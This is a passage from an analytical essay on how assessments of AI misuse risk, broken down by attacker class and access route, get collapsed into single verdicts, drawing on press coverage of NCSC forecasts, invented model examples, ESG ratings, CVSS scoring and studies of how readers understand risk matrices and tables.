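The Independent and Slaughter and May followed the press release closely and, like the release, left out states. The other four used material from the assessment itself, and all included states. TechRepublic also described the table and its three groups. Seven documents can't show how often findings get lost this way, but in this case the agency's press office seems to have simplified the forecast before any journalist did.

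The press release also made the NCSC sound surer about ransomware than it was. In its assessment, the agency said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks in general, but only that it would "likely" contribute to the threat from ransomware. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 75%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. The release applied "almost certainly" to attacks "including ransomware", and The Record and The Independent did much the same.

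Reuters' headline could have named a class of attacker. "AI to help unskilled hackers most at phishing, GCHQ warns" has 57 characters, the same as the headline Reuters ran, and is closer to what the table contained. But it would interest fewer people and leaves out the table's other fourteen cells, so an editor could fairly argue that the broader headline was the better summary.

### The headlines of November 2026

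The same thing happened with the NCSC's annual review in November 2026, except that different attackers remained in the text. In the headline of its press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". Neither the headline nor the sentence below it mentioned an attacker.

Reuters' headline in The Straits Times was that Britain "must expect" an attack, and the Associated Press headline on ABC News was that it "will face" attacks. The AP story opened more carefully, with "will likely face", and attributed the threat to "criminals and states, including China and Russia". Euronews' *UK likely to face AI-powered cyberattacks by 2028, cyber chief warns* (2026) kept the uncertainty in the headline. The forecast was "highly likely", which analysts use to mean about 80% to 90%, so "likely" slightly understated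 it for readers who know that scale. Few would, though, so "likely" was probably the fairest of the three.

None of these headlines mentioned a class of attacker. In the text, The Straits Times and Constantin both covered China, Russia and Iran, though Constantin's headline was about ransomware. Neither reported a separate finding about novices. In 2024, by contrast, nearly every story mentioned unskilled attackers, and states were the group most often left out.

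In both years, the press largely covered the attackers that the NCSC had chosen to emphasise. The agency's 2024 press release dwelt on novice criminals. Richard Horne, its chief executive, later spoke mainly about hostile states in the speech that accompanied the review, and reporters covered the speech. The change in coverage therefore doesn't show that the danger moved from amateurs to governments.

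Headlines that give a single verdict are poor evidence of what editors want, because an editor who prints the verdict from the top of a press release may have no strong preference for that format. To find out, a researcher would have to give editors both a single verdict and a breakdown by class of attacker, and see which they used.

### Headlines about a trial of novices

By comparison, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues studied only one class of attacker, so an editor needed to add just one word to say whom the result applied to.

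Specialist writers did name the class of attacker. The organisation that ran the trial called its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and Rodriguez and colleagues also put "novices" in the title of their reanalysis. A post on a forum for effective altruists was titled *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, which leaves out the uncertainty, since the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

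Articles for general readers had broader headlines. *Bio hazards* reported the trial accurately under the headline "How AI tools could enable bioterrorism". The headline is about what might become possible, so it doesn't contradict the trial, and the article also discusses newer models and the shortage of good data on people with more experience. But a reader who stopped at the headline would not learn that the largest public test on novices had found no significant benefit.

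The New York Times published a long investigation in April, which also appeared as The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The scientists in the headline were testing the models, so they aren't an attacker class. One sentence in the article refers to research, "including a study backed by AI companies", which found that chatbots can teach novices some laboratory skills but aren't particularly helpful with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus. This seems to be the same trial. Unlike most headlines, the sentence specifies the type of attacker and distinguishes single skills from the whole job, but it doesn't name the study, so a reader would struggle to look it up.

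## What is lost when many findings become one verdict?

Anyone who turns a table of findings into one verdict needs a rule for combining them, even if they never write it down. A minister might judge by the worst case, while an economist might add up expected losses. The two can accept every finding and still disagree about which of two models is more dangerous.

### Three ways to combine the cells

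One way to reach a single verdict is to report only the worst finding. The card payment industry's security standard has applied this rule to software flaws, so a merchant doesn't comply if any flaw in its systems scores 4.0 or more out of 10. People apply the same rule to AI when they call GPT-6.2 Astra a "Critical" model without adding that OpenAI gave it that rating for cyberattacks.

The worst-cell rule makes sense if a single success in any cell would be a catastrophe, but it leaves out the harm in every cell except the highest. If the limit is 100 units of added harm a year in any one cell, a model that adds 99 units through each of three attacker classes passes with a total of 297, while a model that adds 101 through experts and none through anyone else fails.

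Another rule is to add up the expected harm from all the attacker classes. The sum for each class is a simpler version of the one that Murray and colleagues used for cyberattacks:

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

This version assumes that the model changes only the success rate, while Murray and colleagues let the number of attempts and the damage change too.

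Adding up harm requires a common unit. Murray and colleagues chose US dollars for simplicity, though they note that cyberattacks can also cause psychological or physical harm, and even deaths. If Model M helped someone shut down the hospital's network, the repair bill would be easy to include, but someone would also have to put a price on the delayed operations.

A single verdict also requires information that tests of a model don't provide. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a test of what a model can do leaves out how often attackers would use it and how much damage they would cause. Their example is phishing. Language models write fluent phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that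 year, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. Writing the emails may never have been the hard part of phishing. These figures are old, and the models have improved greatly since, but a verdict based only on a model's abilities still leaves readers to guess how often attackers would use it and how much damage they would cause.

A third rule is to pick the attacker who gains most. This is the easiest rule to apply, because an uplift trial provides all the necessary data. But the gain can be measured as a multiple or in percentage points, and a multiple becomes enormous when the baseline is close to zero. It is infinite if nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it.

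### Two models with the same total

Two invented models show how much the choice of rule matters. Each year novices make 1,000 attempts, experts make 20 and states make two. A successful attack by a novice does 10 units of harm, one by an expert does 100 and one by a state does 400.

| Attacker | Added harm from Model A | Added harm from Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 × (0.0011 − 0.0001) × 10 = 10 | 1,000 × (0.0141 − 0.0001) × 10 = 140 |
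| Experts | 20 × (0.10 − 0.05) × 100 = 100 | 20 × (0.055 − 0.05) × 100 = 10 |
| States | 2 × (0.55 − 0.50) × 400 = 40 | 2 × (0.50 − 0.50) × 400 = 0 |
| Total | 150 | 150 |

Model A makes novices 11 times as likely to succeed, doubles the experts' chances and raises the states' by a tenth. Yet novices account for the least added harm and experts for the most, because the novices' chance of success was tiny to begin with and is still small after the increase. With Model B, nearly all the added harm comes from novices.

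The two models tie if the assessor adds up the harm, but not under the other rules.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the harm | 150 | 150 | Neither |
| Take the worst cell | 100, from experts | 140, from novices | Model B |
| Largest gain as a multiple | 11 times, for novices | 141 times, for novices | Model B |
| Largest gain in percentage points | 5, for experts and states | 1.4, for novices | Model A |

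All four rows are correct and use the same findings, so an assessor could make either model look better just by choosing the rule.

The equal totals would also mislead a developer about what to do next. Suppose a filter on the public app prevents 90% of the harm that novices add but doesn't affect experts or states. The filter would cut Model B's total from 150 to 24, but Model A's only to 141. For Model A, the developer would do better to vet the customers of its programming interface, which experts are more likely to use, and to protect the weights against theft by states.

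The totals would probably also rest on different evidence. Novices account for 140 of Model B's 150 units, and researchers can measure novices' success rates in trials. Experts and states account for 140 of Model A's 150 units, and assessors rely mostly on opinion to estimate their success rates. A reader who sees only the two totals can't tell that one is less certain than the other.

### When one input changes

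The tie between the models depends on how many attempts novices make. If they make 2,000 a year instead of 1,000, perhaps because word of a jailbreak spreads, Model A adds 160 units and Model B adds 290.

Suppose instead that novices still make 1,000 attempts, but a successful state attack does 1,200 units of harm rather than 400. Model A's total rises to 230, although the model has not changed, while Model B's stays at 150. States now add more harm through Model A (120 units) than experts do (100 units).

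The number of attempts and the harm from each success are also the hardest inputs to estimate. Murray and colleagues compared human experts' estimates with those of language models simulating experts for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The two groups' estimates of the chance that each step would succeed differed by 6% on average and by at most 15%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human experts'.

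Errors like these compound when the estimates are multiplied. If someone underestimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage by 70% each, the total comes out 97% too low. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates could imply an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated ones do.

Even people who agree on all the inputs can report different totals. The human experts thought very large losses were unlikely but possible, so the average loss was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. An assessor who reports the average will therefore sound much more alarmed than one who reports the median.

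### Company sustainability ratings

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six rating agencies gave the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. A company in one agency's top 10% could score below average with another.

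To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and labour practices. They then divided the disagreement into three parts. The last column of this table applies each part to AI misuse.

| Source of disagreement | Share | Example from company ratings | Equivalent for AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: what the agency covers | 38% | One agency includes lobbying and another doesn't | One assessor considers stolen weights and another doesn't |
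| Measurement: how it measures the same thing | 56% | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | One judges uplift by a trial, another by expert opinion |
| Weight: how much each part counts | 6% | Labour practices count for more than lobbying | One successful state attack counts as much as 40 by novices |

The agencies' choices about what to measure accounted for 38% of the disagreement. Only ten of the 64 categories appeared in all six ratings. An investor who saw two different scores for a company couldn't tell whether the agencies disagreed about its conduct or had looked at different aspects of it.

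Zhang uses these results to argue that AI developers need a shared way to describe attackers. Without one, two companies can seem to measure the same risk while they have different attackers in mind. Developers using the same terms could still worry about different threats, but readers would at least see where they differed.

The study also gives some reason to doubt that publishing the cells will settle the matter. The agencies agreed less about the parts than about the overall score. The average correlation was 0.54 for the overall score, 0.53 for the environmental part, 0.42 for the social part and 0.30 for governance. Some of the errors in the parts probably cancel out when an agency combines them. If the same happens with AI misuse, a developer's overall verdict could be more reliable than most of the cells behind it.

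Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) also found that the ratings contain useful information, especially about stock returns, despite the disagreement. They oppose making all agencies use one standard rating, because companies could manipulate it and researchers would have less reason to look for a better one.

Weights accounted for only a small share of the disagreement among these agencies, partly because their rules for combining categories were alike. A simple weighted sum of the categories reproduced their ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%. The rule can matter more for AI misuse, because assessors have no such common practice and taking the worst cell isn't a weighted sum. In the example of Models A and B, the assessors agree on scope and measurement, so their whole disagreement comes from the rule for combining cells.

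Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. A company that did well in one of an agency's categories tended to do well in that agency's others. After allowing for the company and the category, this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An assessor who already thinks Model M is dangerous might likewise rate its uplift a little higher for every attacker. The cells would then partly reflect the verdict they are supposed to support. To guard against this, different people could assess each attacker class without seeing the other results.

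A company can also improve its rating without improving much else. Berg and colleagues worry that chief executives will work towards one agency's target and neglect problems the target leaves out. A developer judged by whether its worst cell stays within a limit would have a similar incentive, because reducing the risk in any other cell wouldn't change the verdict.

### One score for a software flaw

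Security teams often rate the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a non-profit that supports security teams worldwide, published the specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). An analyst first records separate findings about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet and whether they need an account. The system then converts these findings into one number.

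Combining many findings into one score discards a lot of detail. FIRST began with about 15 million possible combinations of findings, sorted them into 270 groups of similar severity and asked experts to compare the groups. Scores run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, which gives only 101 possible scores. On average, about 150,000 combinations share each score.

Some combinations with the same score involve quite different attackers. If everything else about them is equal, these three flaws in a hospital's software are equally severe under CVSS:

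- Anyone within range of the hospital's wireless network can exploit the flaw without an account.
- Anyone on the internet can exploit it if they have an ordinary user's account.
- Anyone on the internet can exploit it without an account, but only when a member of staff views a web page that the attacker has tampered with.

Until the supplier fixes the flaw, the hospital might restrict its wireless network in the first case, review its user accounts in the second and block suspicious web pages in the third. The hospital can't tell from the score alone which to do. The score also doesn't separate novices from experts, because analysts have to assume that the attacker knows everything about the flaw.

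FIRST has rules to limit this loss. Anyone who publishes a score must also publish the findings behind it, in a line of abbreviations called a vector string. Each score should also be labelled with the kinds of findings used to calculate it, because scores based on different kinds have "very different meanings". The basic kind describes the flaw itself. Two others cover whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and how it affects a particular organisation, and each organisation has to add these two itself.

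The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies only the basic findings for the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and warns in its *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". But according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that too many organisations used the basic score to judge their own risk.

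*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) illustrates what these organisations miss. For 113 flaws, the median score under version 3 of CVSS was 7.5, which counts as "high", but a separate system that predicts attackers' behaviour gave a median chance of exploitation of 3%. Scores also varied with the version of CVSS, as the same flaws averaged 6.37 ("medium") under version 2 and 7.55 ("high") under version 3.

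*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four scoring systems and found that they agreed about as often as they would by chance. This is partly because the systems answer different questions, such as how bad an attack would be and how likely it is. These differences cause problems when people call all the answers "risk".

CVSS also has a rule to assume the worst when information is missing. If a company announces a flaw but gives no details, NVD scores it 10.0. This gives companies a reason to publish details, but a 10.0 can then mean either that a flaw is extremely severe or that its severity is unknown.

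The same rule would greatly change the verdict on Model A if nobody had tested how much it helps states. In the worst case, every state attack with the model would succeed, adding 2 × (1.00 − 0.50) × 400 = 400 units and bringing the total to 510. Counting the untested cell as zero would give 110, so the assessor's treatment of that cell would affect the verdict more than all the test results combined.

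### Whether someone has to combine the cells anyway

Despite these problems, the developer has to decide whether to release Model A. If assessors refuse to combine the cells into one verdict, their readers have to do it themselves and may not notice that they are using a rule.

A published calculation is also easier to challenge than an unspoken judgement. Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Someone who rejects Model A's total of 150 can dispute the figure of 20 attempts by experts and propose 40, but has little to argue with if the assessor only says "moderate risk". Murray and colleagues also think that regulators could agree more easily on a limit for expected harm than on capability thresholds.

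This is a good reply when the decision affects everyone. A developer that releases a model to the public has to consider every attacker who can reach it and every possible victim. A regulator is in much the same position. Both need a method for combining the cells, and it is better that they publish it.

The reply is weaker when readers face different attackers. Suppose no state is interested in a small clinic, and novices have no chance against a weapons laboratory's defenses. In this table, each reader counts only the attackers it has reason to fear.

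| Reader | Attackers it counts | Model A | Model B | Which is worse for this reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | All three classes | 150 | 150 | Neither |
| Clinic | Novices and experts | 110 | 150 | Model B |
| Weapons laboratory | Experts and states | 140 | 10 | Model A |

The figures are for all victims together, so they don't predict the clinic's own losses. But they show that no single ranking of the two models would suit all three readers.

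Other readers might count every class, but not equally. Let n, e and s be the weights that a reader gives to harm from novices, experts and states. Compared with Model B, Model A adds 90 more units through experts and 40 more through states, but 130 fewer through novices. Model A is therefore worse for any reader for whom

90e + 40s > 130n

The regulator sees a tie because the two sides are equal when every class has the same weight. A reader who gives novices even slightly more weight than the other two classes will prefer Model A.

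Sometimes the weights don't affect which model is safer. If a Model C added 5 units through novices, 50 through experts and 20 through states, it would add less than Model A through every class of attacker. Any reader who faces at least one of these attackers should then prefer Model C. A single ranking would be enough to identify the safer model, but not to choose safeguards.

A single grade also works well when all readers want to know the same thing. Berg and colleagues note that credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99, partly because creditworthiness is fairly clearly defined as the probability that a borrower will default. Misuse risk has no such definition unless someone specifies the attackers and victims.

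CVSS handles differences between readers by letting them build on the basic score themselves. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains how organisations can do this, with many examples. The complaint from Carnegie Mellon suggests that many never do, so publishing the cells doesn't guarantee that anyone will combine them sensibly. But the clinic can at least work out its own figure of 110 from Model A's three cells, which it couldn't do from the total of 150.

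## Do readers understand a matrix better than plain text or a single grade?

The clinic in the last example can work out its own figure for Model A only if its managers read the three cells correctly. Researchers have tested how well people read tables, text and grades, though mostly using information about flood risks, hospitals, medicines and food.

Someone looking at the table for Model M might want to do any of four things:

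- Find a fact, such as a novice's chance of success through the programming interface.
- Compare two risks, such as the gain from stolen weights for a novice and for a state team.
- Make a choice, such as whether to spend money on filters or on protection against theft.
- Remember the result a week later, in a meeting where nobody has brought the table.

The best format for one task may be a poor one for another. A single grade such as "high risk" is easy to remember, but readers can't work out from it how likely a novice attacker is to succeed.

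### Flood risks in a grid and in a paragraph

The most direct comparison of a table with text is in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* by Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021). They ran two online experiments with 2,699 UK adults in total and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

Their risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, like the one in Britain's National Risk Register, so a risk's position shows how serious it is. But in the table for Model M, the rows and columns only identify the attacker and the access route, and the reader has to look inside the cell for the finding.

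In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw imaginary flood risks called A and B. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. Likelihood had five levels, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and impact had five levels, from "limited" to "catastrophic".

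Eight basic questions asked for facts such as the likelihood of risk A. Another 18 asked for comparisons of risks that depended on the distance between levels, such as which flood risk's likelihood a local government had reduced more.

| Format | Basic questions, out of 8 | Comparison questions, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 6.80 | 7.60 |
| Matrix with square cells | 6.71 | 7.20 |
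| Matrix with growing cells | 6.82 | 7.75 |
| Text | 6.48 | 7.21 |

On the comparison questions, readers given the standard matrix scored no better than readers given text, once chance is taken into account. Readers given the matrix with growing cells did score better than those given text, but only by about half a point.

The type of question affected accuracy far more than the format did. People answered more than 80% of the basic questions correctly but only about 40% of the comparison questions. They could find a flood risk in the grid, but they struggled to tell how much worse it was than another risk.

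A likely reason is that the likelihood levels looked evenly spaced when they weren't. Each level covered chances about five times as high as the level below. A flood moves down one level whether its chance drops from 0.8% to 0.1% or from 30% to 10%, but the first drop is 0.7 percentage points and the second is 20. Specialists also have trouble with such scales. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when equal distances on both axes stood for equal multiples.

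### What better labels did

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, tested whether labels could fix this. Some people saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one below, so both had the same information, but people with the 1–5 labels had to remember the ratio.

The average comparison score rose from 7.61 to 10.39 out of 18, or from 42% to 58%. Part of this gain was almost automatic, because one set of questions asked how many times more likely risk A was than risk B, and people could get the answer from the new labels with little or no arithmetic. But most of the effect remained when the researchers left those questions out.

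The researchers also varied where they put the explanation of the levels. It was either in a separate key or built into the matrix or the sentences. Here are the average comparison scores for all twelve versions:

| Labels and explanation | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5, separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1–5, built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1–625, separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
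| 1–625, built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The new labels also helped readers of plain text. Text with the 1–625 labels and a separate key scored 10.91, far above every matrix with the 1–5 labels, so good labels mattered more than the grid for comparing risks.

The matrices did beat text when the researchers added the basic questions to the comparison questions. Out of 24, the standard matrix averaged 13.99, the matrix with growing cells 14.26 and text 12.90. (A coding error had spoiled two of the basic questions, so the maximum was lower than before.)

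Much of this advantage came from one version of the text, which built the explanation into its sentences. With a separate key, text scored 13.41 and the standard matrix 13.85. With the explanation built in, text scored 12.37 and the standard matrix 14.12. Sutherland and colleagues suggest that the explanations made the sentences too long and dense. This version of the text also left out part of the range of each scale. The experiment is therefore better evidence against putting definitions inside sentences than against using text at all.

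People who saw the 1–625 labels did slightly worse on the basic questions, perhaps because the numbers were unfamiliar. The effect was very weak, but it shows that a change can help readers compare risks while making it harder for them to find a fact.

More people preferred the 1–5 labels (42%) than the 1–625 labels (35%), although the 1–625 labels worked much better. People who had used the 1–625 labels throughout the experiment liked them about as much as the others, so the preference for the 1–5 labels may fade with use.

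The experiments were a weak test of whether people make good choices. Sutherland and colleagues asked people whether a city should reduce a flood's likelihood or its impact by one level, at the same cost. People slightly preferred reducing impact in every format. But if each level on both scales is five times the one below, either option cuts the expected harm by the same proportion, so neither answer is wrong.

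In a report on misuse, words like the NCSC's are the closest equivalent to the 1–5 labels, because readers could learn their order only from a key. An entry such as "1% → 6%" is closer to the 1–625 labels because it shows the size of the step. It is reasonable to expect a similar benefit, but the flood experiments had only one or two risks on each grid, while the table for Model M has twelve cells. A grid may have a bigger advantage over prose when there is more to organise, or it may overwhelm people.

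Exact numbers can also make a rough guess look precise. Sutherland and colleagues accept this but think vague words are worse. They cite the phrase "serious possibility", which intelligence analysts have taken to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

### When the matrix ranks risks wrongly

A reader who understands a matrix can still reach the wrong conclusion, because the matrix may put the risks in the wrong order. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined the mathematics of matrices that combine a likelihood rating and a severity rating into one level of risk. Cox argues that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. They often give very different risks the same rating, and they can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

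It is easy to produce such a reversal with a method that many hospitals use. Jensen, Bird and Nichols (2022), in *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, describe a survey in which 99 of 100 English hospitals that replied had a grid with five levels on each side. The hospitals numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two numbers to get a score. Suppose each level is really five times the one below, as in the flood experiments:

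| Risk | Likelihood level | Impact level | Hospital's score | Size on the fivefold scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | 1 | 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 625 = 625 |
| Moderate nuisance | 2 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 5 × 25 = 125 |

The disaster gets a lower score than the nuisance although it is five times as large, so a hospital that deals with the highest scores first would start with the nuisance.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out the example of a grid with only two levels on each axis, low and high. The grid rates a risk as "high" if it is high on both axes, "low" if it is low on both, and "medium" otherwise.

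Suppose likelihood and severity are each measured from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as "high", and the two always add up to 0.75. An event with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 is rated medium, and its risk is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. An event with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, but its risk is four times as large, at 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. Every medium risk in this set-up is smaller than every low one, so someone who always treats the medium risk as the greater will always be wrong and would do better tossing a coin.

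That is an extreme case, so Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in real data on twelve infections that patients might catch from donated blood in Canada. Severity did fall as frequency rose, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix's "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix reversed the order of low and medium risks only after the researchers added invented data points that followed the same general pattern. They conclude that a matrix can inform a decision but shouldn't drive it.

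Misuse risk could easily have the pattern that causes trouble, since novices may make many attempts that do little damage and states a few that do a great deal. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against ranking such threats by category, for much the same reasons as Cox.

Cox's criticism applies only partly to the table for Model M. The assessor doesn't multiply "novice" by "stolen weights" to get a rating, so the table can't reverse the order of two risks as the hospital's grid did. But if the assessor replaces the figures with words, very different risks can again share a label. For example, if "large gain" means five percentage points or more, it covers both the novice's gain of 5 points through the programming interface and the gain of 20 points with stolen weights. If the assessor colours each cell by combining likelihood and damage,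 all of Cox's objections apply.

Different people can also fill in or colour the same grid differently. The 99 English hospitals used the same scores but had 28 different matrices because they divided the scores into coloured bands differently. Most used four bands, while others used three or five. The same risk could therefore have a different colour at another hospital. Jensen and colleagues also describe a study in which students used a grid to rate photographs of public places with dangerous unprotected edges. The students had learned how a matrix works but not how to judge likelihood or severity, and their ratings were neither accurate nor consistent.

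Oil companies have the same difficulty. An SPE article on 30 oil-industry papers that recommend matrices found that some give the worst risks the highest scores and others give them the lowest. It calls the resulting rankings arbitrary because no standard says which scoring to use.

### How much detail people can use

More detail can make a choice worse. *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2007) studied how people choose between hospitals. An earlier conference summary (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2006) reports on 303 working-age adults with different levels of education who took part in three studies.

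In one study, people compared three hospitals. Some saw five facts about each hospital's cost and quality, while others saw those five and four more about other matters. People who saw fewer facts understood the important ones better and were more likely to choose a high-quality hospital. In a second study, making only the most important measure easier to judge also led to better choices. In a third, people did better when a higher number always meant a better hospital. The benefits were greatest for people less comfortable with numbers.

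In a Dutch experiment reported in *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012) showed 414 people 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about each of three hospitals. The number of facts had almost no effect.

| Facts about each hospital | Comprehension questions correct, out of 5 | Chose the best hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 97% |
| 7 | 3.8 | 97% |
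| 11 | 3.9 | 97% |
| 15 | 4.1 | 99% |

After adjusting for differences in the makeup of the groups, the researchers found that people given seven facts understood slightly less than people given three, though they rated the information as more useful. Age and literacy mattered more than the number of facts.

Zwijnenberg and colleagues suggest their result differed from that of Peters and colleagues because participants in the Dutch experiment had nothing to trade off. One hospital was at least as good as the others on every measure. In the study by Peters and colleagues, the best hospital was also the most expensive, so people had to decide how much quality was worth.

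The invented models from the last section differ in the same way. Model C adds less harm than Model A through every class of attacker, so readers should be able to pick it from a table of almost any length. Model A adds more harm than Model B through experts and states but less through novices. If the hospital results carry over, extra cells are most likely to confuse readers choosing between A and B, who also most need to know how the harm differs by class of attacker.

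But it is harder to decide what to cut from a table of attackers, because the clinic and the weapons laboratory need different rows. Peters and colleagues could identify the important facts because everybody choosing a hospital wants roughly the same things from it.

### Small tables with a baseline

A small table can work very well if it contains the right numbers. In 2009 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of a "drug facts box", a table of what happens to people with and without a medicine. American adults saw advertisements for real drugs, with either the usual page of small print or the box in its place.

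In the 231-person trial on heartburn drugs, 68% of the people with the box chose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of those with the small print. In the other trial, with 219 people, 72% of those with the box correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug reduced risk, compared with 9% of those without it. Most people without the box overestimated the benefit, often by a factor of ten or more.

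Of the formats tested in these trials, the drug box is most like the table for Model M, because both give results with and without the drug or model. A drug's benefit corresponds to a model's uplift, and the result without the drug corresponds to the baseline. The trials suggest that people can use such pairs of numbers and tend to overestimate the effect without them.

However, the usual small print often didn't include those numbers. The trials therefore compared a table of useful facts with text that lacked them, so they can't show whether the same facts would have worked as well in a paragraph. The flood experiments are better evidence on that, and they found a much smaller difference.

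Reviews of health information provide some support for using tables. *Addressing health literacy in patient decision aids* (McCaffery, Holmes-Rovner and colleagues, 2013) lists methods that improved understanding among less literate readers in at least one study. These methods include putting numbers in tables or pictures rather than text, giving related risks the same denominator, and presenting the essential information first or by itself. A guide from AHRQ, a US health research agency, includes some of the same advice but rates the evidence for it as low overall.

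### What a single grade does well

Grades have done well in trials of food labels. In 2018 Manon Egnell and colleagues published an experiment with about 1,000 people in each of 12 countries. Participants ranked three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one of five labels. One was Nutri-Score, a coloured grade from A to E. Another listed the amounts of fat, sugar, salt and energy, and what share of a daily limit each amount made up.

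Nutri-Score improved the rankings most, followed by traffic-light colours for each nutrient, and the detailed list improved them least. Some of the researchers had helped to develop Nutri-Score, but the result was the same in all 12 countries.

This is good evidence that a grade helps people compare things when the experts who set it and the people who read it want the same ranking. Unlike the three pizzas in the experiment, which had a correct order, Models A and B have no order that suits every reader. They would get the same grade, although Model A adds 14 times as much harm from the attackers the weapons laboratory fears.

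A person with a salt-related illness has the same problem with Nutri-Score. Salt may matter far more to them than its weight in the grade reflects, so the detailed nutrient list could be the better label for them.

Design can make detailed information quicker to judge without reducing it to one grade. *Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards* examined how ten German websites presented death rates after a heart procedure. People more often chose the hospital with the lowest rate when the site used bar charts with traffic-light symbols, listed hospitals in order of performance or stated whether a high number was good or bad. Because each website combined several of these features, it is hard to tell which helped.

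### A card about AI systems

One experiment did use reports about AI. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a one-page card with a full impact assessment report. The card had an overall risk level under the EU's AI Act, short lists of benefits and risks, checkboxes showing whom each risk affected, and technical details. The report covered the same topics in longer prose.

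The 235 participants, all in the United States, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the population by age, sex and race. They read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. Each person used the card for one system and the report for the other, and wrote an email supporting or opposing each one. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which format the writer had used.

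| Readers | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Overall, the emails averaged 3.33 with the card and 2.12 with the report. The card helped specialists at least as much as the public, which suggests that a short format is also useful to people who know the subject well. Members of the public were the most likely to prefer the card, though, at 70%, compared with 58% of developers and compliance experts.

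The scores measured how well people argued, not whether they were right. An email scored highly if it made a clear recommendation and backed it with varied arguments, such as ones about risks, data and benefits. The card had separate sections on these, so it may have worked partly as an outline for the email. There was no correct decision about either supermarket system, so someone could have scored 5 for a persuasive email that misjudged the danger.

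The experiment also can't show whether tables or verdicts work better, because the card contains both. To find out which part helped, researchers would need to test one version without the overall risk level and another with only the overall risk level.

Some participants distrusted the card because it was so short, and one developer suspected that something was missing from "the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues mention an earlier study in which non-experts found a short description of an AI model easier to understand than a long one, but the short description made them trust the AI slightly less.

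### A week later

In the flood and Dutch hospital experiments, people could still see the information when they answered. The results therefore help little in predicting what a minister will remember from a briefing read days earlier.

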